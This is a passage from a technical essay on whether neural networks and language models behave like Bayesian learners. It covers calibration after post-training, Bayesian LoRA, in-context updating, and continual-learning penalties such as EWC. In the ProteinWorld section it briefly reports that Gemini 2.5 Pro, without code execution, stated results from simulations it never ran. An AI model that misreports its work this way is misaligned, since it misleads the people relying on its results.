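The free energy formula, nL + λ log n, also approximates the right-hand side when one region of weight space dominates. A Bayesian's total loss therefore exceeds that of the best fixed weights by only about λ log n. With λ = 50, the excess is about 691 over a million examples, and by the millionth example it grows by only about λ/n, or 0.00005, per new example. In this sense, ignoring uncertainty about the weights adds little loss when data is abundant.

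A single pass of SGD produces a sum of the same form, because the training program measures the loss on each batch before updating the weights on it. The sum measures how well the model predicted text it had not yet seen. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* also interprets the sum as the length of the code needed to compress the corpus using those predictions.

But SGD makes each forecast from a single setting of the weights, not from the posterior average. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) gives the formulas for the two sums side by side, and they differ only in how each forecast is made. A training run's total is therefore not the probability that the network's prior assigns to the corpus.

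*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) shows that forecasting from one random draw from the posterior, instead of the average, adds to the expected loss on each example. The extra loss equals the KL divergence from the posterior before that example to the posterior after it. For the assistant, this is 0.05 on the first pick and 0.14 on the second, which raises the total from 1.53 to 1.73. The extra loss is largest when an example changes the posterior a lot, and it shrinks as data accumulates. Gradient descent from random starts gives exact posterior draws in some linear models and in infinitely wide networks. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks trained with SGD lack this guarantee, though in their tests the sum of the training losses still helped to predict final accuracy.

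*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) distinguishes following the rules of Bayesian inference from matching a Bayesian predictor's losses. If a Bayesian reference model describes how the data arise, any other predictor's expected extra loss equals the total KL divergence between the two sets of forecasts. A small extra loss therefore shows only that the forecasts were close.

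### Calibration without a posterior

Pretrained models are well calibrated, as Aitchison's argument predicts. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this on full answers as well as single tokens. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Their study covers more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, with models of about 0.5 to 70 billion weights. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion weights.

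Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration without appealing to a posterior. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss, and the adjustment is simple enough that pretraining should already have found it. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They conjecture that pretraining achieves this whenever the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. Models can do so for trivia, but often can't for mathematics problems that need several steps. When the pretrained models reasoned step by step on grade-school mathematics, they became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of their answers.

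The theory applies to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where a model could match what people write and still be wrong.

A calibrated forecast also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose one group of users has made a million picks, half of them brief, and another group has made only two, one of them brief. The right forecast is 0.5 for both. If each group then makes another brief pick, a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over each group's rate raises the forecast to 0.6 for the small group and 0.5000005 for the large one. Suppose a simple model instead stores one adjustable number for each group, the log-odds of a brief pick. One step of SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 raises both forecasts to about 0.51, because the step depends only on the current forecast and the new pick.

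A large network might learn an internal marker of how familiar a topic is, since that can help it predict text. But plain SGD doesn't use such a marker to set how far the weights move. A well-calibrated model can therefore be a poor starting point for further learning, changing too much where its evidence is strong and too little where that evidence is weak.

### Where the argument stops

Post-training changes the objective, so Aitchison's argument no longer applies. Suppose a calibrated model assigns 60% probability to one answer and 40% to another, and a developer then rewards it with one point for each correct answer. If it gives the likelier answer with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The reward pushes the model to give the same answer every time, which makes its measured confidence 100% while its accuracy is 60%. Under the log-loss,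 the best q would still be 0.6.

Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern. Many of the post-trained models they studied were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The pretrained version and the one with supervised fine-tuning, both trained on the log-loss, were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that changing the loss harms calibration more than changing from web text to conversations.

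Format also affects confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. It also attributes overconfidence to benchmarks that give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a blind guess never lowers the score. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2. Rewording the questions and pooling the answers improved the pretrained model's calibration only slightly, since it was already good on single wordings. The study suggests that post-training may cause overfitting.

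Reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and calibration improved on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with no loss of accuracy.

Repeated data is the other large exception, and it may become more common. Aitchison expected datasets to keep growing, making Bayesian networks less useful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) worry instead that data will run short, because web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. To simulate a shortage, they trained models on only 200 million tokens. Loss on held-out text began to rise when the models made too many passes over the data or had too many weights.

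Part of the remedy was a much larger penalty on big weights, up to about 30 times the usual one. Averaging the predictions of several models helped further. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would level off at 3.43 for a single model as it grows, and at 3.27 for an ensemble of 300-million-weight models as more are added. The difference raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 17%. They averaged log-probabilities and chose the training settings that gave the best ensemble, so this isn't a true posterior average. They also trained one 300-million-weight model to imitate an ensemble of eight, which kept 83% of the gain, so most of the benefit to forecasts doesn't require storing several sets of weights.

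Batch size also matters more when data repeats. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that smaller-than-usual batches work better, probably because their noisier steps limit overfitting.

### What Bayesian approximations add

Overconfidence is most obvious with small fine-tuning sets. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on several tasks. On a small set of two-way common-sense questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76%, but log-loss worsened from 1.66 to 2.61. The fine-tuned model was so confident when wrong that its log-loss was far above 0.69, the score for giving each answer a 50% probability.

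Most attempts to fix this use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to a layer's weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has about 66,000 weights instead of 17 million, which makes an approximate posterior practical to compute. A *Laplace approximation* fits a bell curve around the trained adapter, using the curvature of the loss. *Variational* methods learn a centre and a spread for the adapter's weights during training. Ensembles train several adapters from different random seeds. The model then typically averages forecasts from several adapters. Researchers have also applied such methods to reward models.

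The reported gains can be large. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) cut calibration error by up to 84% compared with ordinary LoRA, on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Training took about 1.2 times the resources. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) improved calibration without losing accuracy by randomly switching off parts of the adapter. The method in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) needed only about 1,000 extra parameters.

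Samplawski and colleagues interpret these gains more cautiously. They compared the Bayesian methods with *temperature scaling*, which uses held-out data to fit a single number that makes all of a model's forecasts more or less confident. On a standard question set, temperature scaling was competitive with two leading Bayesian methods. The Bayesian methods clearly helped when training data was scarce, but their advantage disappeared as the training set grew, much as Aitchison would predict. Most of the Bayesian methods also ran the network ten times for each forecast.

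The Bayesian methods did better when the model had to choose what to learn from. In one test, each method began with ten labelled examples and repeatedly picked ten more to have labelled. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached a lower log-loss than the ordinary methods. Choosing well requires identifying the uncertainty that more data would remove, which temperature scaling can't do.

With several sets of weights, one can separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness. In the assistant example, the entropy of the averaged forecast, a standard measure of total uncertainty, is 0.69. The entropies of the two hypotheses' forecasts average 0.63. The remaining 0.06 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the disagreement between the hypotheses. One can compute only the total from a single network that forecasts 0.49.

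In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2025) tried this separation on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. They fine-tuned its last attention layer on science textbooks, once with SGD and ten times in parallel with a method that adds the noise needed to sample the posterior. Then they tested whether uncertainty was higher for Samoan translations of science statements, which were unlike the fine-tuning data, than for the English versions. The score is the chance that a random Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty than a random English one. It was 0.80 for the single SGD model, 0.90 for the ensemble's total uncertainty, and 0.95 for its epistemic part. The ensemble was slightly worse at predicting the English statements, with a loss of 4.40 against 4.20 for the SGD model. Drawing the samples from one long run instead of ten parallel ones did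 not improve epistemic uncertainty, perhaps because that run stayed in a single region of the posterior.

All these fine-tuning methods freeze most or all of the pretrained weights at single values. The approximate posterior can reflect how little evidence the fine-tuning set contained, but it represents no uncertainty about what the frozen weights encode, including whatever the model learned about human values from its original corpus.

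## Does a trained model update its beliefs correctly as it reads?

A user can give a trained model new evidence in the prompt, relying on in-context learning instead of fine-tuning. If in-context learning follows Bayes' rule, a model could learn what a user values from a few messages, even if gradient descent handles evidence badly.

### Why predicting text rewards inference

Suppose a network trains on many users' picks in the running example. If it ignores each user's history, its best forecast is a probability of 0.52 for a brief pick every time, which gives an average log-loss of 0.69. A network given each user's wish would forecast 0.8 or 0.4, and its average log-loss would be 0.62. To close that gap, the first network has to infer the type of user from the earlier picks.

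The loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability of the next item given everything so far. *Everything Is Prediction* gives the formula for a corpus that mixes several sources, which in words is:

P(next | text so far) = sum over sources of P(next | source, text so far) × P(source | text so far)

This is the posterior predictive, with the sources as hypotheses and their shares of the corpus as the prior. After ten picks, eight of them brief, the posterior for "brief" is 0.92 and the best forecast is 0.77. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* likewise states that no predictor adapts to a new task faster than the Bayesian one, averaged over the tasks in the training mixture.

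Xie and colleagues used this idea to explain in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022). They assumed that each training document has a hidden "concept" that determines a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. They also assumed that the language model fits the distribution of these documents perfectly. A prompt with worked examples differs from these documents because it joins independent examples end to end. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still converge on those of the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided the examples distinguish the concepts strongly enough to outweigh the confusion from the joins.

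Agarwal, Dalal and Misra tested the prediction on tasks where the exact posterior is known, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". The tasks have too many possible cases for a network to memorise. In one, each symbol has a different partner, and the network sees some of the pairs. With 20 symbols and five pairs revealed, the partner of a new symbol is equally likely to be any of the remaining 15. In the other, the network tracks the hidden state of a hidden Markov model. Small transformers matched the exact probabilities to within about a thousandth of a bit, while networks of similar size without attention did far worse.

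So a transformer can carry out Bayesian updating in a single pass through its layers. But these transformers were tested on the same kind of sequence they were trained on, and the log-loss argument guarantees nothing about prompts unlike the training data.

### Tests on general language models

One test doesn't require a posterior computed outside the model, because conservation of expected evidence also applies to forecasts. After two picks, the assistant in the running example forecasts 0.49. A brief pick would raise this to 0.55, and a full one would lower it to 0.43. If we weight these two forecasts by the assistant's own probabilities for the two picks, their average is 0.49, the same as the current forecast. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

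In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes ran martingale tests on the language models of 2024 and found violations. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink as it should with more data. *Everything Is Prediction* adds that the order of the examples in a prompt affects the predictions, which is another departure from Bayes' rule.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether pretrained models update as Bayes' theorem requires, given the likelihoods the models themselves assign. In one item, a speaker names a favourite author. The researchers recorded the model's probabilities for "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" before and after adding a remark that the speaker likes social observers. They also recorded the probability it gave that remark when the speaker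 was a fan of each author. If the remark is four times as likely from an Austen fan as from a Shakespeare fan, the odds of Austen over Shakespeare should rise fourfold. The study's *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the logarithms of the required and actual changes in odds, over 6,460 comparisons.

The coefficient rose with model size in all five families, with one exception within the GPT-2 family. For Llama 3, it rose from 0.66 at 1.2 billion weights to 0.74 at 8 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient's correlation with the logarithm of the number of weights was 0.91.

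The updates were too small, though, which can happen even when the correlation is high. When the actual changes are plotted against the changes Bayes' rule requires, the slope is between 0.30 and 0.48 instead of 1. At a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by only about three, much as in a tempered posterior that gives each piece of evidence half its weight. Even the best models updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Imran and colleagues couldn't explain the small updates, but the updates were smallest for the least likely remarks, so the test's wording may be part of the cause. The largest model tested had 15 billion weights, and none of the models had gone through post-training.

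GPT-4o, a post-trained model from 2024, seemed to make the opposite error in a check reported in *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025). Their system searches datasets for findings that would surprise a language model, so it measures the model's belief before and after each result by asking many times whether a hypothesis is true and counting the answers. For "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan", the belief was 0.96. After the researchers gave the model 25 facts in favour and 25 against, it fell to 0.51, as if the prior had no effect. Their formula for combining the prior with the evidence gives 0.74.

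That check covers a single hypothesis, and 0.74 isn't the only Bayesian answer. The formula simply averages the answers from before and after the evidence, 0.96 and 0.51. If the facts are independent and equally strong on both sides, they cancel, and the belief should stay at 0.96. If the belief is an estimate of how often new facts will support the hypothesis, the answer depends on how many facts the prior is equivalent to. A prior equivalent to 32 facts gives 0.68, and one equivalent to two facts gives 0.52. So 0.51 is a clear mistake only if the prior rested on a good deal of evidence. That is plausible for health and lifespan, but the test didn't measure it.

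Wrong updates are harder to dispute in the game of 20 Questions, because some answers rule candidates out completely. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o regularly proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers. GPT-4o also became confident too soon, and both problems grew as the game went on. The paper also points to an underlying inconsistency, which is that a language model implies different joint probabilities for a hypothesis and an answer depending on which it generates first. Under Bayes' rule, the probabilities must be the same in either order.

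To fix this, they had the model check each candidate hypothesis against every earlier answer, discard those that failed and treat the rest as equally likely. The system then asked the question with the highest *expected information gain*, the part of the uncertainty about the answer that comes from disagreement between hypotheses. "Is this person European?" splits a list of celebrities well, but "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is useless because the answer would be uncertain even if one knew who the person was. The full method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting and also improved film recommendations based on inferred preferences.

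### What reasoning and tools add

These results predate or leave out the current practice of letting a model write out its reasoning before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested the same models with and without written reasoning.

The researchers first checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. Someone who gives 0.6 to one team winning a match and 0.5 to the other would pay 1.10 for two bets that together always return 1.00. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule produced such a contradiction in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model.

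In the main test, ProteinWorld, a model must work out which of eight classes an invented protein belongs to, using the results of up to six experiments. The prompt states the prior and every distribution needed to compute the likelihoods. Without reasoning, all five models tested gave posteriors far from the correct one after only a few experiments. By the end, the probability they gave the true class was over 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian who chose experiments by the same rule. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it far too much or too little probability.

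The three models that supported reasoning came close to the exact posterior when they used it, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the exact Bayesian did. The remaining errors were arithmetic slips. In a harder version, the likelihoods have no simple formula and must be simulated. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code it reported results from simulations it had never run. When the researchers gave it a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and closely matched the exact answer. Filbry and colleagues also found that models with reasoning may no longer need elaborate support like that in *BED-LLM*.

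### How the results fit together

The results from the wind tunnels and the general tests are compatible. The log-loss argument applies to text like the training corpus, where the model has to predict what someone will write next. A web page that lists 25 points for a claim and 25 against it probably ends undecided, whatever its author believed at the start. A model that predicts such pages well should answer near 0.5, which would be a correct prediction of the document but the wrong answer about lifespan. The order of examples can also carry information in real text, since writers often put their best evidence first. Sensitivity to order could therefore be correct Bayesian inference about documents, even though it is an error in a test where order is irrelevant.

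A second reason is that a network has a fixed number of layers in which to combine the evidence before it produces each token. A wind-tunnel network can use all of them for one kind of problem, whereas a general model has to handle every kind of text. Written reasoning spreads the calculation over thousands of tokens. Filbry and colleagues got very different results from the same weights, which suggests that the models had learned Bayes' rule but couldn't carry it out in one step.

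Reasoning works best when the prompt gives the prior and the likelihoods, as it does in ProteinWorld. No prompt can give them for a person's values, so the model has to use its own. In 20 Questions, which is closer to that situation, Filbry and colleagues compared each posterior with the one implied by the model's own likelihoods. Reasoning helped all three models, but even the best stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions.

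### Teaching a model with a Bayesian's guesses

A developer can also train a model to update better within a single pass. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2024) found that Gemma 2 did no better at inferring a user's preferences as it received more information. To address this, Qiu (2025) fine-tuned models on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

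The task is to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, each with a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one the user prefers. The user gives each feature a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplies each feature's value by its weight, and picks the flight with the highest total. There are at most 625 combinations of weights, so a program can keep a probability for each one. The program updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of the user's choices, then recommends the flight with the highest expected total.

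One copy of the language model was trained on the program's recommendations, and another on the user's true choices. The recommendations made better training data, even though they are sometimes wrong, especially in early rounds when the program has little evidence.

This is surprising, because the log-loss argument implies that training on true choices should also lead to the posterior predictive. The likely explanation is that true choices are noisy. In the running example, after one brief pick and one full pick, the next pick is brief 49% of the time. A model would need about 8,000 records of true picks from that situation to distinguish 49% from 50% by two standard errors. The Bayesian program recommends "full" every time, so a single record gives the right answer. True choices also depend on facts about the user that the model can't yet know, while the program's guesses depend only on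 evidence in the prompt.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the resulting models, mainly versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. On new users, the Bayes-trained model agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time and the truth-trained model 69%, while the original model was near the chance level of a third. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either fine-tuned model. Measuring agreement with the program favours the model trained on the program's guesses, so the models' mistakes are more informative. When the Bayes-trained model was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the truth-trained model. Its uncertainty also followed the program's more closely, with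 a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30 for the truth-trained model.

The researchers then looked for the program's beliefs inside the networks. They trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to recover the probabilities of the user's weights. The beliefs became readable in the middle layers of both fine-tuned models. The probes' estimates of the belief held before the last round had a KL divergence from the program's belief of 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the truth-trained one.

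A network can contain a belief without using it, so the researchers next changed the belief directly. They averaged the network's internal activity from 500 cases with a strong preference, such as a liking for low prices, and blended that average into its activity during a different conversation. If the network uses the belief, its recommendation should change when the program's would and stay the same otherwise. On this test, the Bayes-trained model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 and the truth-trained model had 0.52, where chance is 0.5. Random patterns of the same strength had almost no effect.

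Two further experiments separate the quality of the beliefs from their use:

| | Bayes-trained | Truth-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the program | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Agreement when explicit arithmetic replaces the model's own last step | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Response to a belief pattern from the same model | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Response to a belief pattern from the other model | 0.61 | 0.61 |

In the second row, the researchers computed the best flight from the beliefs that their probes recovered. For the Bayes-trained model, this was barely better than the model's own recommendations, so its remaining errors come mostly from imperfect beliefs. For the truth-trained model, the gain was 9 percentage points, so the model had information about the user that it didn't use in its recommendations. In the last row, swapping the patterns helped the truth-trained model and hurt the Bayes-trained one,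 so the Bayes-trained model also has better beliefs.

The evidence on transfer to other tasks is less detailed. Qiu reports that the skill generalised beyond the training task, including to hotel recommendations and online shopping. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran their internal tests only on flights, and they leave open whether the same beliefs and calculations appear in other tasks. Transfer matters because someone has to write the Bayesian program first, and although a program can list 625 kinds of traveller, nobody can list every set of values a person might hold. The method would help with values only if practice on small, computable problems also improved inference on large ones.

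### Fast learning that does not last

In-context updating is attractive for learning about values mainly because it is fast. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) gives the example of a recommender that has to work out a user's tastes over several interactions. A model that does this in context can start with a prior drawn from its whole corpus and revise it after one message. It can also weigh new evidence against old. One step of SGD changed the forecast as much for a group with a million recorded picks as for a group with two, but a model that reads the picks in its prompt has the information to treat the groups differently.

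The flight models' way of updating would still need to change before it suited human values. The simulated users never change their minds, so the models learned to ignore the order of the evidence. If a real user's wishes had changed, an old choice would count as much as a recent one. The truth-trained model also represented what the user wanted but left much of it out of its recommendation, so an assistant that infers people's values correctly might not act on them.

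The model's updates also last only while the text that caused them is in its context. When Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the information flow inside the Bayes-trained model, its agreement with the program fell to 0.68 if it could only gather all the evidence at the end, and to 0.56 if it could only revise a running belief round by round. This suggests that the model mostly recomputes its beliefs from the conversation instead of keeping a posterior that it could use elsewhere. A product can save notes and paste them into later prompts. Without such notes, the next conversation starts from the prior in the weights, so a misunderstanding about what people want will recur even if a thousand users have already corrected it.

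## When does fine-tuning equal a Bayesian update?

An update that is to outlast the conversation has to go into the weights. Bayes' rule has a simple recipe for that. The posterior from the old data becomes the prior for the new data:

P(weights | old and new data) ∝ P(new data | weights) × P(weights | old data)

The old data are no longer needed, because the old posterior contains everything they implied about the weights. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017) start from this recursion in *Variational Continual Learning* and point out that the old posterior is narrow for weights that strongly affect the old predictions, so new data can barely move them. It is wide for the other weights, which stay free to change.

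### What plain fine-tuning leaves out

Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, much as a Bayesian update uses the old posterior as its prior. But fine-tuning inherits only one value per weight, without any measure of how strongly the old data constrained that value.

Even in a model with one adjustable number, the result of SGD can depend on the order of the data. The number here is the logit, or log-odds, that a user will say yes when asked whether an answer helped. It starts at 0, which means a forecast of 0.50. Each step of SGD on the log-loss adds the step size times the forecast error, which is 1 minus the forecast after a yes and 0 minus the forecast after a no. With a step size of 1, a yes raises the logit to 0.5 and the forecast to 0.62. A no then lowers the logit by 0.62, to −0.12, and the forecast to 0.47. If the no comes first, the forecast ends at 0.53. A Bayesian with a uniform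 prior over the user's rate of saying yes ends at 0.50 in either order.

The later answer has more effect because it contradicts a forecast that has already moved, so its error is larger. With a step size of 0.1, order has almost no effect on a single pair, which leaves the forecast at 0.4997. Order matters more when the data arrive in blocks, as they do when a developer fine-tunes on last month's feedback and then on this month's. At the same step size, a hundred yeses followed by a hundred noes leave the forecast at about 0.14, and the reverse order leaves it at 0.86, while the Bayesian forecast is 0.50 in both cases. Shuffling all 200 answers together would also bring SGD close to 0.50, but the developer would need to have kept the first hundred.

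### The step size sets the weight of the evidence

A Bayesian's steps get smaller as evidence builds up. The first yes moves the uniform-prior forecast from 0.50 to 0.67, which SGD would match with a step size of 1.39. After 50 yeses and 50 noes, one more yes moves the forecast by only 0.005, which SGD would match with a step size of 0.04. For a user who says yes about half the time, the matching step size is roughly 4 divided by the number of answers so far. A fixed step size of 0.1 is therefore right after about 40 answers, but too small well before that and too large well after.

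Repeated passes over the same data also give it more weight. Five passes over a single yes, at a step size of 1, raise the forecast to 0.83. A Bayesian would need five separate yeses to reach 0.86. The result of the five passes is close to a tempered posterior with a power of 5, and further passes push the forecast towards 1.

Stopping early has the opposite effect, and we can work out the prior it implies. Suppose the loss on the new data is quadratic in some weight, with curvature a. After k steps of size ε, gradient descent leaves about e^(−kεa) of the distance between the old value and the new optimum. A Bayesian update with a normal prior centered on the old value, with variance v, leaves 1/(1 + va) of it. When the new data only weakly constrain the weight, these fractions are nearly equal if v = kε, so the number of steps times the step size acts as the variance of the prior. The match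 fails when the data constrain the weight strongly. With the same v and kεa = 10, the Bayesian update leaves 9% of the distance and gradient descent leaves less than 0.01%. The implied prior also has the same variance for every weight, regardless of how much old evidence there was about each.

### Penalties that act as priors

The obvious fix is to penalize moving the weights away from their old values. For one weight θ, the penalty is (s/2)(θ − θ_old)², where s is its stiffness. Like weight decay, this acts as a Gaussian prior, but centred on the old weight instead of zero, with variance 1/s.

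With the right stiffness, the repair works very well on the one-number model. In the earlier example, one group had two recorded picks and the other had a million, and SGD moved both forecasts equally after one more brief pick. Suppose we set each group's stiffness to the curvature of its old log-posterior in the logit, including the uniform prior. That curvature is 1 for the small group and about 250,000 for the large one. The new forecasts are then 0.60 and 0.5000005, the same as the Bayesian's.

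A network needs a separate stiffness for each weight. Suppose the old data hold one weight in place with a stiffness of 100 and another with a stiffness of 1, and the new data pull both towards values one unit away with a stiffness of 10. Under Bayes' rule, the first weight moves by 0.09 and the second by 0.91. Unpenalised training eventually moves both by the full unit, ignoring the old evidence. A uniform penalty with a stiffness of 10 moves both by 0.5, which is too far for the first weight and not far enough for the second.

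*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) estimates these separate stiffnesses. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it from the Laplace approximation, the same bell-curve fit that others later applied to LoRA adapters. At the old optimum the old log-posterior is at a peak, so its slope is zero and its curvature is the first thing that matters nearby. The full curvature has an entry for every pair of weights, so EWC keeps only one entry per weight. It estimates that entry with the *Fisher information* F, which one can compute by averaging the squared slope of the model's log-probability over the old examples. The new training run then minimises

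L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

where the sum runs over all the weights. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, repeats the derivation with more care and shows what λ stands for. F is the curvature per example, so the total curvature is F times the number of old examples, and λ takes the place of that number. Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead chose λ by trying several values. That may give better results, but the old evidence then counts for whatever worked best in the tests.

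They tested the method on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. Plain SGD quickly lost the first task while learning the second. A uniform penalty preserved much more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. EWC preserved the first task and learned the second. They also trained a game-playing network on sets of ten Atari games, with human-level play scored as 1 and each game's score capped there. The total stayed below 1 with plain gradient descent, while the network with EWC learned several games. That network also had a memory of recent play and a few weights reserved for each game, so its performance did not depend on EWC alone. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on shuffled and rotated digits that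 EWC forgets much less than plain training, though it learns new tasks slightly less well.

The approximation is still crude. Huszár notes that a Laplace approximation tends to understate the posterior's spread when data are finite, and that equating F with the curvature assumes near-perfect predictions on the old task. No language model predicts ordinary text that well. EWC also gives each weight its own stiffness, which ignores how weights act together. In the two-weight network that multiplies its input by u and then by w, raising u and lowering w by the same small amount barely changes the output, so the old data hardly constrain that move. EWC penalises it as heavily as raising both weights by that amount, which does change the output.

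### From the third dataset on

An assistant that keeps learning will go through many updates, and Huszár found that the original version of EWC stops being Bayesian at the third task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues described keeping a separate penalty for each earlier task, which discourages the network from moving away from the weights it had reached after that task. But the weights reached after the second task already reflect the first task as well, so when the network learns a third, the penalties count the first task's data twice.

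Suppose three years of feedback are equally informative about one weight, and the best values for each year alone are 0, 6 and 12. The right answer is their average, 6. The weight is at 0 after the first year and 3 after the second. With two separate penalties, the third update averages 0, 3 and 12, which gives 5. The first year then counts for half of the result, the second for a sixth and the third for a third. If an AI were learning what people want this way, the oldest feedback would have the most influence.

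Huszár's correction uses a single penalty, anchored at the latest weights, whose stiffness is the sum of the stiffnesses from all earlier datasets. In the example, the penalty has a stiffness of 2 and is anchored at 3, and combining it with the third year's 12 gives 6. The storage it needs also no longer grows with the number of tasks. Huszár concedes that a developer who tunes λ separately for each task may never notice the bias, because the tuning can compensate for it. *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights* (2022) cites a reply in whose title the EWC team calls its penalty "empirically valid". A badly justified penalty can still be useful, but tuning it requires a measure of success, such as accuracy on old digits, and nobody has a test set for the right values.

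### When the old posterior is only approximate

*Variational continual learning* (VCL), the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, keeps a mean and a variance for every weight throughout training. At each update, it looks for the set of means and variances that minimises

KL(new approximation, old approximation × likelihood of the new data, rescaled)

This would be exact if the true posterior always had the assumed shape. It doesn't, so every update loses some information, and the losses can accumulate. Nguyen and colleagues therefore keep a small sample of old examples, a *coreset*. They leave these examples out of the running approximation and add them just before the model makes predictions, so no example counts twice. They report better results than earlier methods on several tasks. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) substantially improved the results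 on digits. It attributes a "pruning effect", in which some of the network's units go unused, to the assumption that weights are independent.

A better approximation to the posterior does not necessarily solve the problem. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the computationally intensive sampler that earlier gave the best approximation of neural network posteriors. After each task, the researchers fitted a smooth distribution to the samples and used it as the next prior. The network still forgot its earlier tasks. In examples simple enough to solve by hand, they also found that even exact updating does badly when the model's assumptions about how the data arise are wrong.

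One such error, holding on to outdated information, matters a lot for values. *Hidden Markov Neural Networks* observes that EWC, VCL and similar methods are designed to prevent forgetting and have no way to discard information that no longer applies. Suppose 90% of users' first million answers are yes, and then users change their minds and only 10% are. A Bayesian who assumes a fixed rate will still forecast 0.83 after 100,000 of the new answers, while plain SGD with a step size of 0.1 would catch up within a few hundred. SGD's short memory helps here but would be a defect if the rate were fixed. A Bayesian can handle both cases by including hypotheses about change. *Hidden Markov Neural Networks* does this by letting the weights drift between datasets, which widens the old posterior before each update.

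Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, works out exactly what approximate updates lose. The approximate posterior q_old stores a simplified version of each old example's loss, such as the quadratic in EWC. The simplified loss is accurate near the old weights and goes stale as the weights move away. To get the result that training on everything together would have given, one has to minimise

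expected loss on the new data + KL(q, q_old) + Σ expected (true loss − simplified loss)

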